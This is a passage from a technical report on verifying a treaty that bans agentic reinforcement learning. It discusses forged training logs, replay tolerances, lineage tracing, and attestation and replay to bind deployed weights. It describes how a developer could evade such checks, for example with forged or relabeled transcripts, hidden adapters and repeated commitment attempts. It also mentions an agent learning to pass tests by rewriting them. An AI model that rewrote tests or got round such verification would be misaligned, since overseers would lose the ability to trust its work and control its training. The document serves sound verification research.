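The coincidence ends if the developer uses the same batch again. A then moves the weight to 1.525 and B moves it to 1.45, so a third checkpoint would distinguish them. Coincidences are also harder to produce with more weights. In the example, four freely chosen numbers have to satisfy one equation. A substitute batch for Dunmore would have to satisfy 100 billion equations at once and consist of plausible text.

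### The dispute over logs as proof of non-use

The argument about false logs began with privacy law. In the European Union, people can ask a company to delete their data. If the company trained a model on that data, it may also have to remove the data's effect on the model, which researchers call machine unlearning. The dependable way to do this is to retrain the model without the data. A company might offer a training log that doesn't contain the data as proof that it retrained.

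Thudi and colleagues argue that the log proves no such thing. In their terms, one dataset "forges" another if, for every recorded step, it contains a batch that satisfies

d(wₜ₊₁, g(wₜ, x̃ₜ)) ≤ ε

where g is the update rule, x̃ₜ is the substitute batch and ε is the tolerance for one step. The checkpoints stay the same and only the account of the data changes. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, substitutes almost certainly exist if the two datasets come from the same source and the batches are large enough. Two large opinion polls of the same population agree for the same reason: the average of a large sample hardly depends on who is in it. They conclude that a company can show non-use only by opening the training process itself to outside audit.

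In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) use such logs to defend a company against a membership inference test, which guesses from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. They took records that were in the data and produced logs that omitted them but still passed verification. This worked for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST (handwritten digits) and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

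A log like this can help a defendant, who only needs to raise reasonable doubt, but Dunmore has to remove the verifier's doubt. If a company can produce a passing log for a training history that never happened, a passing log can't prove Dunmore's history on its own.

Membership tests can't prove that a model was trained on undeclared data either. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an accuser would need to know how often the test wrongly flags a model that never saw the data. Measuring that rate would require retraining a large model without the data, which is impractical.

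Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Thudi and Kong. They give conditions that a verifier can check on a recorded checkpoint with little computation, and prove that a checkpoint meeting them is unforgeable at that step, meaning that only one set of examples could have produced it. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method classed as forgeable.

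The two sides use different definitions. Thudi and Kong allow a small error at each step. Baluta and colleagues allow none, on the grounds that computer arithmetic is deterministic. They also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues give the fullest reply so far in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They think zero tolerance is realistic only if the verifier has the original hardware and software, so they measured how much honest re-runs differ on several kinds of network, including transformers (the kind used in language models). They compared these differences with the errors that published substitution methods leave. The substitutes' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of hardware noise would catch them.

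Suliman and colleagues also asked whether exact substitutes exist. For fully connected networks, a simple type, a substitute must solve a system of linear equations that may have infinitely many solutions. It must also be a valid training example, such as an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 255. They conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible, which would help the verifier a great deal, but nobody has proved it. They consider Baluta and colleagues' proof too narrow because it covers only the known kinds of substitution.

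Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how quickly substitute data points become rare as the tolerance ε tightens. In their general result, the volume of the set of substitutes shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times tighter makes this bound ten billion times smaller. Even a tiny set can contain substitutes, and a forger would search for them rather than draw points at random. However, Dixit and colleagues expect substitutes to look unlike ordinary data, so statistical tests on the declared batches might expose them. The result also assumes that data vary continuously, whereas text is discrete.

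Near-duplicate records are a problem even with strict rules for selecting batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving unlearning, selects batches with publicly verifiable random numbers so that the developer can't pick convenient ones. This doesn't help when the dataset contains another record with practically the same gradient, so the system also flags records that are suspiciously alike.

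These results are less worrying for a tool-only agreement than for privacy. A privacy case may depend on one record among thousands like it. Kong and colleagues couldn't produce valid logs for outliers, and rollouts full of tool calls and error messages are unlike most web text. Dunmore would also have to disguise a whole stage of training rather than one record. This extrapolates from image classifiers, though, and assumes the verifier uses a tight tolerance.

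### How much the tolerance lets through

The rule-of-thumb tolerance for proof-of-learning is a few average updates, which leaves a lot of room for substituting batches. If each update has size u, swapping one batch for another can change the result of a step by up to 2u, when the two updates point in opposite directions. Ignoring effects on later steps, a tolerance of 4u would therefore accept any two substituted steps in a segment, whatever data they used. A tolerance at the level of hardware noise would accept a substituted step only if it gave almost exactly the same update.

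Bit-exact replay allows no error, but each type of AI chip adds and rounds numbers in its own way. The verifier therefore needs either the same type of chip used in training or an exact description of its arithmetic.

Even then, an honest record will contain some mismatches. Chips occasionally corrupt a number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this happens about once per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Dunmore's run takes 6.25 million chip-hours, so its record would contain roughly 60 to 600 such errors. If the verifier re-runs 300 of the 10,000 segments, it should expect between 2 and 19 to fail even if Dunmore did nothing wrong.

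Treating every mismatch as a violation would therefore wrongly accuse honest developers, but excusing mismatches would let dishonest ones hide violations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing honest mismatches from dishonest ones as an open problem. A verifier could perhaps apply a narrow tolerance to the segments that fail, and investigate if there are too many or if they cluster at one point in training.

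### One computation with two descriptions

For a tool-only agreement, exact replay also has a blind spot that no tolerance can fix. In the February example, one of four rollouts passed the tests. Set the baseline b in the update formula to zero, and the three failures drop out, because their scores are zero. What remains is

¼ ∇ log π(successful rollout)

Supervised fine-tuning on what the model wrote in that rollout moves the weights in exactly the same direction. So a transcript could record the same update as a step of reinforcement learning or as fine-tuning on a worked example, and the update would pass bit-exact replay under either name. The two descriptions differ only in whether the text already existed or the model wrote it a few minutes earlier and a scoring program selected it.

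This applies only to the simplest kind of reinforcement learning. With a baseline of 0.25, as in the original example, the update also makes the failed attempts less likely. Ordinary fine-tuning never does this, so a verifier who re-runs the step could tell the difference. For the simplest kind, the verifier has to find out when the text was created.

### What timing adds

Shavit suggests that the developer commit to the training data and settings before the run starts, with the chips logging the hash. Dunmore then can't tailor its declared data to fit W or include rollouts from the run itself, because neither W nor the model that would write the rollouts exists yet. Shavit notes that it's unclear how to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where the data arise during training. Under a tool-only agreement, that limitation helps the verifier, because a run that used only data fixed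 in advance can't have been online reinforcement learning.

To get the full benefit, Dunmore would have to commit to its fine-tuning data before pretraining begins. Otherwise the pretrained model could write rollouts between the two stages. Developers may resist committing this early because they couldn't improve the fine-tuning data afterward. An early commitment also can't exclude rollouts written by older models.

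A record that the developer produces afterward is much weaker evidence. Two 2026 papers acknowledge this limit in a related problem, proving that an AI company answered a customer's request with the model it advertised. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the company commits to the intermediate results of a computation and then proves randomly chosen parts. The proof covers a replay in simplified arithmetic, which the paper says is "not evidence that an earlier native floating-point execution took place". *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks the ordinary arithmetic instead, but describes the resulting claim as one "about possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what".

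The limit also applies to training because both kinds of proof establish that the prover has numbers that satisfy a set of equations. The equations for an answer connect a prompt and a model to a response, and those for training connect starting weights and data to W. Neither set includes the time of the computation or the serial number of a chip, so numbers computed a month later satisfy the equations equally well.

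Song argues that this does little harm when a company sells answers, because recomputing a valid trace costs at least as much as honest computation, so the company saves no money by doing it. A developer hiding agentic reinforcement learning has other motives, and Shavit assumes it may spend more on a false record than it spent on the original training.

Commitments don't help much unless someone else controls their order. Lim and Yong tested what happens when the commitment itself determines which parts a company must prove. With GPT-2, a cheating company could make a new commitment and see the resulting selection in 12.5 milliseconds. If a check catches 95% of false records, the company could keep trying until it got past, which would take a quarter of a second on average. Lim and Yong therefore want an independent service to accept exactly one commitment per request before anyone can know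 the selection. A training registry would need a similar rule. If Dunmore could register several transcripts for one run, it could later present whichever was most convenient.

The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues ties the record to actual events at several points. After Dunmore publishes its first commitment, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and Dunmore must prove that it performed one full training step on them. The auditor also signs the end of the run's hash chain before revealing which steps it will check.

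However, Dunmore produces all of these hashes and could compute them for what Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call "phantom computations", so the design needs the devices on the network cables. The stronger version is a passive device that the auditor owns. The weaker one is a network card running signed software, which is easier to install but less secure against a government. With either version, engineers still have to work out how to match the raw bytes on a cable to the numbers in the training record.

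*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, relies even more heavily on network taps. The taps give the verifier hashes of the traffic as it happens, while the developer keeps the readable data. The verifier can later demand a random sample for evaluation in a secure facility. Cankaya expects this evidence to identify each pass of data through a model, including when it ran and on what hardware. The plan depends on guards, cameras and inspections to stop anyone from bypassing the taps.

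Even simple timestamps would help expose the seven-hour detour between checkpoints 9,000 and 9,001. If Dunmore has to register a hash of each checkpoint with an outside party as soon as it exists, the hashes should arrive about every 225 seconds, and a seven-hour gap would stand out. Dunmore might blame a power failure, but the verifier would know which segment to re-run. If Dunmore instead spread the seven hours over all 10,000 segments, each would take only 2.5 seconds longer, which is too little to notice, so the verifier would have to rely on re-runs with a tight tolerance.

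### Ruling out every other transcript

Shavit says the verifier should check that the transcript is valid and also establish that no other valid transcript could have led to the recorded weights. The simplest alternative is a transcript with no training, in which the recorded weights are just the random starting weights. To rule this out, Shavit requires all starting weights to come from a known generator and a short seed. A 64-bit seed allows about 1.8×10^19 different sets of starting weights, a tiny fraction of all possible sets, so Dunmore couldn't find a seed that happens to give weights it has already trained.

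Shavit's formal definition, called Proof-of-Training-Transcript, is less absolute. A protocol is "F-hard" if no method that takes less than F time can turn the true transcript into a false one that the verifier accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂. Other valid transcripts may exist, as long as finding one takes at least F time. If δ₂ is 0.05, a protocol can meet the definition even if the verifier accepts some quickly made false transcripts 90% of the time.

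A transcript counts as false only if it differs from the true one by at least δ₃ in its data or δ₄ in its settings. If δ₃ were 0.1% of Dunmore's 15 trillion tokens, two transcripts could differ by almost 15 billion tokens and still count as the same. Dunmore's entire fine-tuning set has only a few billion tokens, so a tool-only agreement would need a separate and much stricter threshold for each stage of training.

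No known protocol meets the definition. Shavit considers this strictly harder than proof-of-learning, which researchers have broken more than once. The result of Baluta and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only which data could lead from one recorded checkpoint to the next, and a different transcript might pass through different checkpoints. The simple update with two descriptions is also a counterexample, because relabeling it takes almost no time. To exclude it, the transcript would need trustworthy evidence of where each text came from.

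Early commitment makes it easier to come close to the standard. Of the transcripts that lead to W, the verifier has to exclude only those that Dunmore could have committed to before it knew what W would be. Dunmore also has to commit without knowing how the verifier will test the record. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

If a protocol did meet the standard, the verifier would know how Dunmore made W and could remove one run from the list it has to check. Shavit also proposes that companies voluntarily publish hashes of their transcripts, and concedes that this "would not prove the companies *hadn't also* trained undisclosed models". Even a transcript that is provably the only one possible would not rule out such models, because it covers W and not a copy that Dunmore trains further.

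## Reinforcement learning inherited from starting weights and training data

Suppose Dunmore has convinced the verifier that its declared steps lead to W, that it took those steps, and that none of them was reinforcement learning. W may still have the skills of a model that went through such training. The transcript records what Dunmore did with its inputs, but not how those inputs were made. The effects of someone else's agentic reinforcement learning can reach W through the starting weights, training text that another model wrote, or weights that Dunmore merges into its own.

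### Starting weights with a past

If Dunmore downloaded an agent from the internet, fine-tuned it for a few minutes on harmless text, and declared exactly that, every segment would pass re-execution.

Shavit describes a less obvious version, in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last ended. A run of 10^23 operations could be reported as twenty runs of 5×10^21, each below the 10^22 threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. Shavit's rule that every run must start from random weights with a known seed would prevent both versions.

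Taken literally, this would also forbid the ordinary practice of fine-tuning an existing model in a separate run. A workable version would accept an existing checkpoint if it and every checkpoint it was trained from, back to a random seed, had a verified transcript. Most public weights have no such transcript.

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many have public weights, and they don't think governments can stop people from using these models, so their draft limits only further training. A tool-only agreement with the same clause would allow whatever agentic reinforcement learning the models had already received, and Dunmore could build on an agent released the day before the agreement took effect.

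### Supervised training on a reasoning model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The best-known evidence that distillation passes on the results of reinforcement learning comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper begins by reporting that reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

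The developers trained the full R1 model with both reinforcement learning and supervised stages. They then fine-tuned smaller public models, called students, on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that they did this instead of running reinforcement learning on the students. To compare the two methods, they also applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, one of the public base models used as students.

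| Test | Supervised training on R1 samples | Direct reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The student did better on every test. An honest transcript of its fine-tuning would contain only supervised steps.

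The size of the advantage depends on how well the developer does the reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by Mistral on a 24-billion-parameter model, in which distillation averaged 60.71 and reinforcement learning 58.91. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B with a stronger reinforcement learning recipe averaged 93.6% on three sets of mathematics problems, ahead of the R1 student's 91.4%. The distilled model was ahead or close behind in all three comparisons, so if a transcript includes no reinforcement learning, a verifier still can't conclude much about whether the model has its benefits.

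Most of these tasks have only one step, however, and a tool-only agreement needs evidence about action over many steps.

### Passing on tool use

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a recorded trajectory. A coding agent has to adapt a program to a new version of a library. It runs the tests, finds that the library no longer has a function the program needs, and substitutes the apparent replacement everywhere, which breaks something else. The agent then undoes the change, adds a small compatibility layer, and runs all the tests again. The record includes how the agent found the fault and recovered from its own mistake, along with details that matter only for that program.

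A developer can train a student on such records with nearly the same objective as in pretraining:

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens i that the agent wrote

Here z is the whole record, and π_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to each token given everything before it. The student takes the tools' responses as input but isn't trained to predict them. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) trains students this way, as does *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which uses 30,395 demonstrations. The formula contains no reward, and the student doesn't act in any environment during training.

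*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a student model learns from such records. The researchers turned questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, into tasks with automatic tests. Four large models served as teachers and attempted the tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The researchers took 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher, on a common set of tasks, and used them to fine-tune two Qwen3 students, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They then tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of terminal tasks.

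| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

After training on 15,300 trajectories, the larger student scored 24.3%, about seven times its earlier score. Skill at multi-step work therefore transfers to the student, though not in proportion to the teacher's overall strength, since the best agent produced the weakest students.

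Yang and colleagues attribute this to working habits. DeepSeek-V3.2 usually inspects files before changing them and checks the result afterward, while Claude Opus 4.6 takes fewer steps. When the researchers removed the inspecting and checking from what the student learned, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Training on 2,500 unsuccessful DeepSeek-V3.2 trajectories brought the larger student to 16.1%, slightly above its score after training on 8,100 successful Claude trajectories. A rule against training on an agent's successful solutions would therefore leave a large gap, because it would still allow training on failed attempts.

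Student models also copy behavior that doesn't suit them. In *ToolVision* (2026), the teacher's vision was good enough that it rarely needed a tool to locate objects in images, and a student trained on 4,257 of its trajectories rarely used the tool either. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* warns that learning agentic behavior may weaken a small model's ordinary reasoning. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) says imitation provides "baseline competence" but recommends additional safeguards for long tasks, where small errors compound.

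The Terminal-Bench experiment doesn't separate what the teachers learned through reinforcement learning from what they learned in other ways. The students' training history is also unclear, because *Scale or Reason?* reports that the Qwen3 developers used distillation for their smaller models too. The experiment is still good evidence that trajectories transfer agentic skill to students, however the teachers acquired it.

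Training the student takes very little compute. If the average trajectory has 10,000 tokens, training Dunmore's model on 15,300 trajectories takes 9×10^19 operations, which is 23 seconds on the full cluster and about a hundredth of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft.

### Merging with another model

When two models descend from the same base, a developer can subtract the base's weights from those of the agent and add the difference to the other model:

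v = W_agent − W_base
W_merged = W + v

*Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses this kind of arithmetic on public checkpoints to extract a reasoning ability associated with reinforcement learning and transfer it without further training. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) studies three models trained by reinforcement learning for coding, tool use and long-term memory. It finds that existing merging methods are poorly suited to the weight changes from reinforcement learning, so merging may lose part of what each model learned.

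For Dunmore, the addition takes about 10^11 operations, one hundred-billionth of the lowest threshold. It may not count as training, because the MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" through learning or search, and adding two lists of numbers involves neither. An agreement should therefore treat v as an input with its own history.

Merging is less of a concern if the developer started from its own random weights. A public agent built on a different base would probably not be compatible with W, so Dunmore would first have to train an agent from a copy of its own model.

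### Tracing the lineage

A lineage graph shows all of these routes together. Each model or dataset is a point, and arrows lead to it from everything that went into making it. Suppose Dunmore's staff wrote 300,000 of the million responses in its fine-tuning set, and a public model called Helper generated the rest. Another company had made Helper by fine-tuning a public base model on an agent's trajectories.

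| Item | Made from |
|---|---|
| W, the certified model | Dunmore's pretrained model and its fine-tuning set |
| Pretrained model | Random weights from a declared seed and 15 trillion tokens of web text |
| Fine-tuning set | 300,000 responses by staff and 700,000 by Helper |
| Helper | Public base model and recorded trajectories |
| Recorded trajectories | Agent |
| Agent | An unknown model, by agentic reinforcement learning |

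The agent influences W through the trajectories, then Helper, then the fine-tuning set. The transcript of W covers only the last step, in which Dunmore trains W on the set. A commitment to the set doesn't identify who wrote the responses in it.

The rule that would rule out such influence is recursive. An item x is clean if it is an accepted endpoint, or if

(no agentic reinforcement learning made x) and (every input to x is clean)

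Every branch must end in either random initial weights or data known to come from no forbidden model. Dunmore's graph fails this requirement at the agent. Even without the agent, two branches would fail it, one ending in the public base model, whose training nobody has verified, and the other in the web text.

Dunmore could repair the fine-tuning branch by paying people to write 700,000 new responses. Repeating the fine-tuning on 3 billion tokens would then take seven and a half minutes on the full cluster. If the verifier rejected the web text, Dunmore would have to repeat the entire 26-day run.

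Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, by Anthony Aguirre, contain a similar proposal. Aguirre's "compute causal graph" includes every computation whose result could have changed a model's output. The graph extends back through model-written inputs and stops where a human has significantly changed the input. It would also include a model that only chose which web pages to keep, even if that model wrote none of them. Aguirre uses the graph to add up computing power, so a distilled model's total includes its teacher's training. The same graph could be used to look for a forbidden method.

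### Why a practical rule needs a threshold

Dunmore can't establish who or what wrote 15 trillion tokens of recent web text. The DeepSeek-R1 developers faced a smaller version of this problem. They wanted to repeat their reinforcement learning experiment on a base model that had not seen reasoning trajectories from other models. They couldn't have been sure of that with a newer model, so they used Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024.

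Some developers also add model-written text on purpose. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, models rewrote or otherwise transformed 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, a pretraining dataset. The lineage of such a dataset includes every model that transformed part of its text.

Even a tiny share of trajectories in the training data could matter. One millionth of Dunmore's web text is 15 million tokens, enough for 1,500 trajectories of 10,000 tokens each. Yang and colleagues used only 1,100 trajectories in one experiment, and their larger student scored 14.6%. Trajectories scattered through pretraining would probably have much less effect than the same number in a final round of fine-tuning, so a threshold should depend on the text's place in training as well as its amount.

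Filtering by content may miss some influence. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote only sequences of numbers. Student models fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too. The paper attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a model. That would limit how far the finding applies. A preference for cats is also much simpler than the ability to debug a program. Still, a verifier shouldn't assume that text without tool calls is free of an agent's influence.

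Existing rules for counting compute stop the tracing at different points. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) excludes the compute used to create open resources that already existed. If Helper was public before Dunmore began, the tracing would stop at Helper and not reach the agent, whereas under Aguirre's method it would continue.

The European Union's approach is closer to Aguirre's. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a distilled model's compute total includes the compute used for the original model. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. These rules are precedents for counting a model's ancestors, but they count only computing power, which the European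 Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call an "imperfect proxy" for capability. A small amount of agentic reinforcement learning in an ancestor would barely change the total.

A workable tool-only agreement could require a complete lineage for starting weights, merged weights and fine-tuning data, where inherited reinforcement learning has the strongest influence and the sources are few enough to trace. For pretraining text, it could limit the share of suspected agent output or accept archives fixed before a certain date. The date would be easier to verify than the share, but Dunmore's model would lack information about later events.

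### Whether imitating an agent counts

All of this assumes that an agreement forbids training on an agent's trajectories. It could instead permit supervised training on them. Zhang and colleagues define agentic reinforcement learning by how training works, which would exclude the student's training because it has neither a reward nor an environment. This definition is easier to enforce, since the verifier wouldn't have to find out who wrote each response.

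There is also a safety argument for permitting imitation. Cohen and colleagues worry about systems that learn to maximize a reward, whereas an imitator learns to predict what its source would do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that an agent that imitates well-aligned human behavior closely enough should be aligned too. It also expects imitation to limit capability, because "even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the source".

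Both points are much weaker when the source is an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent's ability, rather than a person's, then limits the student's capability. The theoretical guarantee in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) holds only if the demonstrators never attempt the unwanted behavior. In the February example, an agent may learn to pass the tests by rewriting them. A developer that keeps only trajectories with passing tests will keep the ones in which the agent rewrote the tests, and the student will learn to do the same.

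Selecting successful attempts for training also serves partly as a reward. Fine-tuning a model on its own successes is the simplest form of reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning it on another model's successes differs only in which model made the attempts. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) mostly removes even that difference. The student acts in its own rollouts, a teacher accepts or corrects each move, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The student practices multi-step action without receiving any reward for the result, so a ban that depends on reward would allow this method.

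The opposing view is that regulation should depend on what the finished model can do. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to how autonomously they operate. It describes systems in which one component works out a plan, and developers then retrain another component to do similar tasks without planning. A ban on long-term planning agents would not cover the retrained component, even though it does what the planner worked out.

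However, if an agreement counts everything that passes on an agent's skill, it is hard to set a limit on what counts. Luo and colleagues include memories, written instructions and workflow software among the places where a teacher's knowledge can persist. If an agent wrote a good debugging guide, Dunmore's model might perform better with the guide in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

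Whether to exempt imitation depends on what the parties fear. If they mainly fear the motives that reward maximization might produce, they need to know whether students inherit an agent's goals along with its habits. Yang and colleagues measured task performance, which doesn't show whether this happens. If they fear capable autonomous agents from any source, exempting imitation would defeat the agreement, because a company not bound by it could train the agent and sell the trajectories. Dunmore could then legally acquire much of the skill in under a minute of training.

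## Checking that deployed models run the certified weights

The fourth condition is that the deployed models are W. To check it, the verifier needs binding, which is evidence that a model in use runs the certified weights and no others. That evidence must also cover the software and settings around the weights, because they affect the model's replies too.

### The parts of a deployed system

| Part | What it does | How Dunmore could change it without touching the file W |
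|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn text into predictions | Not possible |
| Adapter | Adds a small trained correction to the weights | Load an extra file beside W |
| Number format | Stores each weight with fewer digits, to save memory | Serve a converted copy, which has a different hash |
| System prompt | Puts hidden instructions before the user's text | Edit the instructions |
| Tools | Carry out actions that the model writes | Connect a browser or a terminal |
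| Memory | Brings notes from earlier sessions into the prompt | Let notes accumulate |
| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models | Send some requests elsewhere |

A hash of a model's weights verifies only the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that X ran a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025. A hash of Grok's weights would not have revealed any of these changes.

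Adapters matter most for a tool-only agreement because they can store the results of training. A low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W is 10,000 by 10,000 and the adapter has rank 8, B and A together contain 160,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in W. At that ratio, an adapter for Dunmore's whole model would take about 320 megabytes, compared with 200 gigabytes for the weights. Dunmore could train the adapter by agentic reinforcement learning and load it beside an unchanged W, and the weight file it showed an inspector would still match the certified hash.

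The verifier therefore needs a commitment to the whole configuration. In Song's design, the company commits to the weights as stored, the number formats, the hidden prompts, the templates that assemble the model's input, and the rule for choosing words. If Dunmore serves a compressed copy of W, it can commit to that copy too, and the verifier can repeat the conversion to confirm that the copy came from W.

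### Attestation by the hardware

Some AI chips can sign a statement about what they have loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, it hashes its software, and that software hashes the model file. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with the certified ones.

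Changing one bit of a file changes its hash, so this method detects an adapter merged into W as easily as a completely different model. It detects a separate adapter only if the signed statement covers every file the software loads, or if the software blocks files the statement doesn't cover. The verifier has to inspect the software to determine whether either condition holds.

Song points out that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys, firmware and defenses against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. It also works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would accept it. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

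*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI models in use. Fifteen are based on existing commercial technology, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself. Such a state might subvert the attestation or lie about which model it runs. Published figures for the cost and error rate of attestation for this use are hard to find.

Cankaya suggests an optional check that doesn't depend on a chip's signature. The verifier asks for random pieces of the data that a server supposedly holds in memory and times the answers. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A quick answer shows that W is present, but the server could also hold an adapter. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this timing check can tell one AI server's memory from another's.

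### Repeating the computation behind a reply

A verifier with a trusted copy of W can also check a reply by repeating the computation. Because the model picks its words partly at random, even a correct repetition would normally produce different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes this difference by having the company and the verifier use the same random seed.

At each position, the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, generated from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total:

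token = the i that maximizes ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply through W in a single pass, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the text, and works out which token W should have produced at each position. If Dunmore sent a different token, the verifier records how far that token's total fell below the expected token's, then averages the shortfalls over many tokens.

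Rounding still causes small differences, but more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They measured detection accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detection of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. When only the stored record of the conversation so far had lower precision, detection took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from a mixture of hardware, the simple average couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on the largest model.

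The company only has to share its seeds for the method to work. For faster detection, it can also record compact fingerprints of the model's internal numbers, called activations, which reduced the tokens needed to detect 4-bit compression to two. An earlier fingerprinting system, *TOPLOC* (2025), stores 258 bytes per 32 tokens and reported 100% accuracy in detecting changed models, prompts and precision. Karvonen and colleagues dispute the claim about precision, saying that *TOPLOC*'s fixed threshold misses minor changes such as compression.

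*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) also explains that fingerprints show only that a model could have processed a text, not that the model wrote it. A hidden agent could write Dunmore's replies, and Dunmore could then run the text through W to produce perfect fingerprints. The shared seed exposes this because, to pass the check, the agent would have to choose the same words that W would have chosen with that seed.

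Karvonen and colleagues deliberately introduced several errors but did not test an adapter or a fine-tuned model. Their results still suggest that an adapter could be hard to detect, because more than 95% of tokens often matched even with minor errors. An adapter trained for work in a terminal might hardly affect an answer about cooking, so the verifier would need to sample the kind of task Dunmore trained the adapter for.

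Exact replay makes it harder for a small change to go undetected. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya finds that most of the apparent randomness in AI chips comes from missing information about the order in which they performed additions. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, number format and division of work among chips stayed the same. The company must also record one whole number per pass for the batch size, which is how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya found true randomness only in certain routines for models compressed to whole numbers, where parallel additions finish in an unpredictable order. A program running on ordinary processors reproduced the results of four types of NVIDIA chip for a model with 4 billion parameters.

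In principle, such a replay would expose almost any active adapter, because an adapter changes the numbers the model computes even when the chosen word stays the same. But the record has to include a hash of those numbers. If Dunmore commits only to the text, an adapter goes unnoticed in every reply whose words it doesn't change. Cankaya's reported comparisons vary the hardware, software, batch size and number format, but not adapters, so it remains a prediction that replay would detect them.

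### Network taps and sealed replay

Re-executing replies, like re-running training, requires secrets that Dunmore won't give a rival government. It also works poorly if Dunmore chooses which replies to submit. Cankaya's design for MIRI addresses both problems by recording everything first and selecting replies afterward.

1. A customer's request enters a group of AI servers over a monitored cable, and the reply leaves by the same cable. A network tap copies all the traffic, including file transfers and maintenance sessions.
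2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting the contents. Only the hashes go to the verifier. Dunmore receives an identical copy and recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
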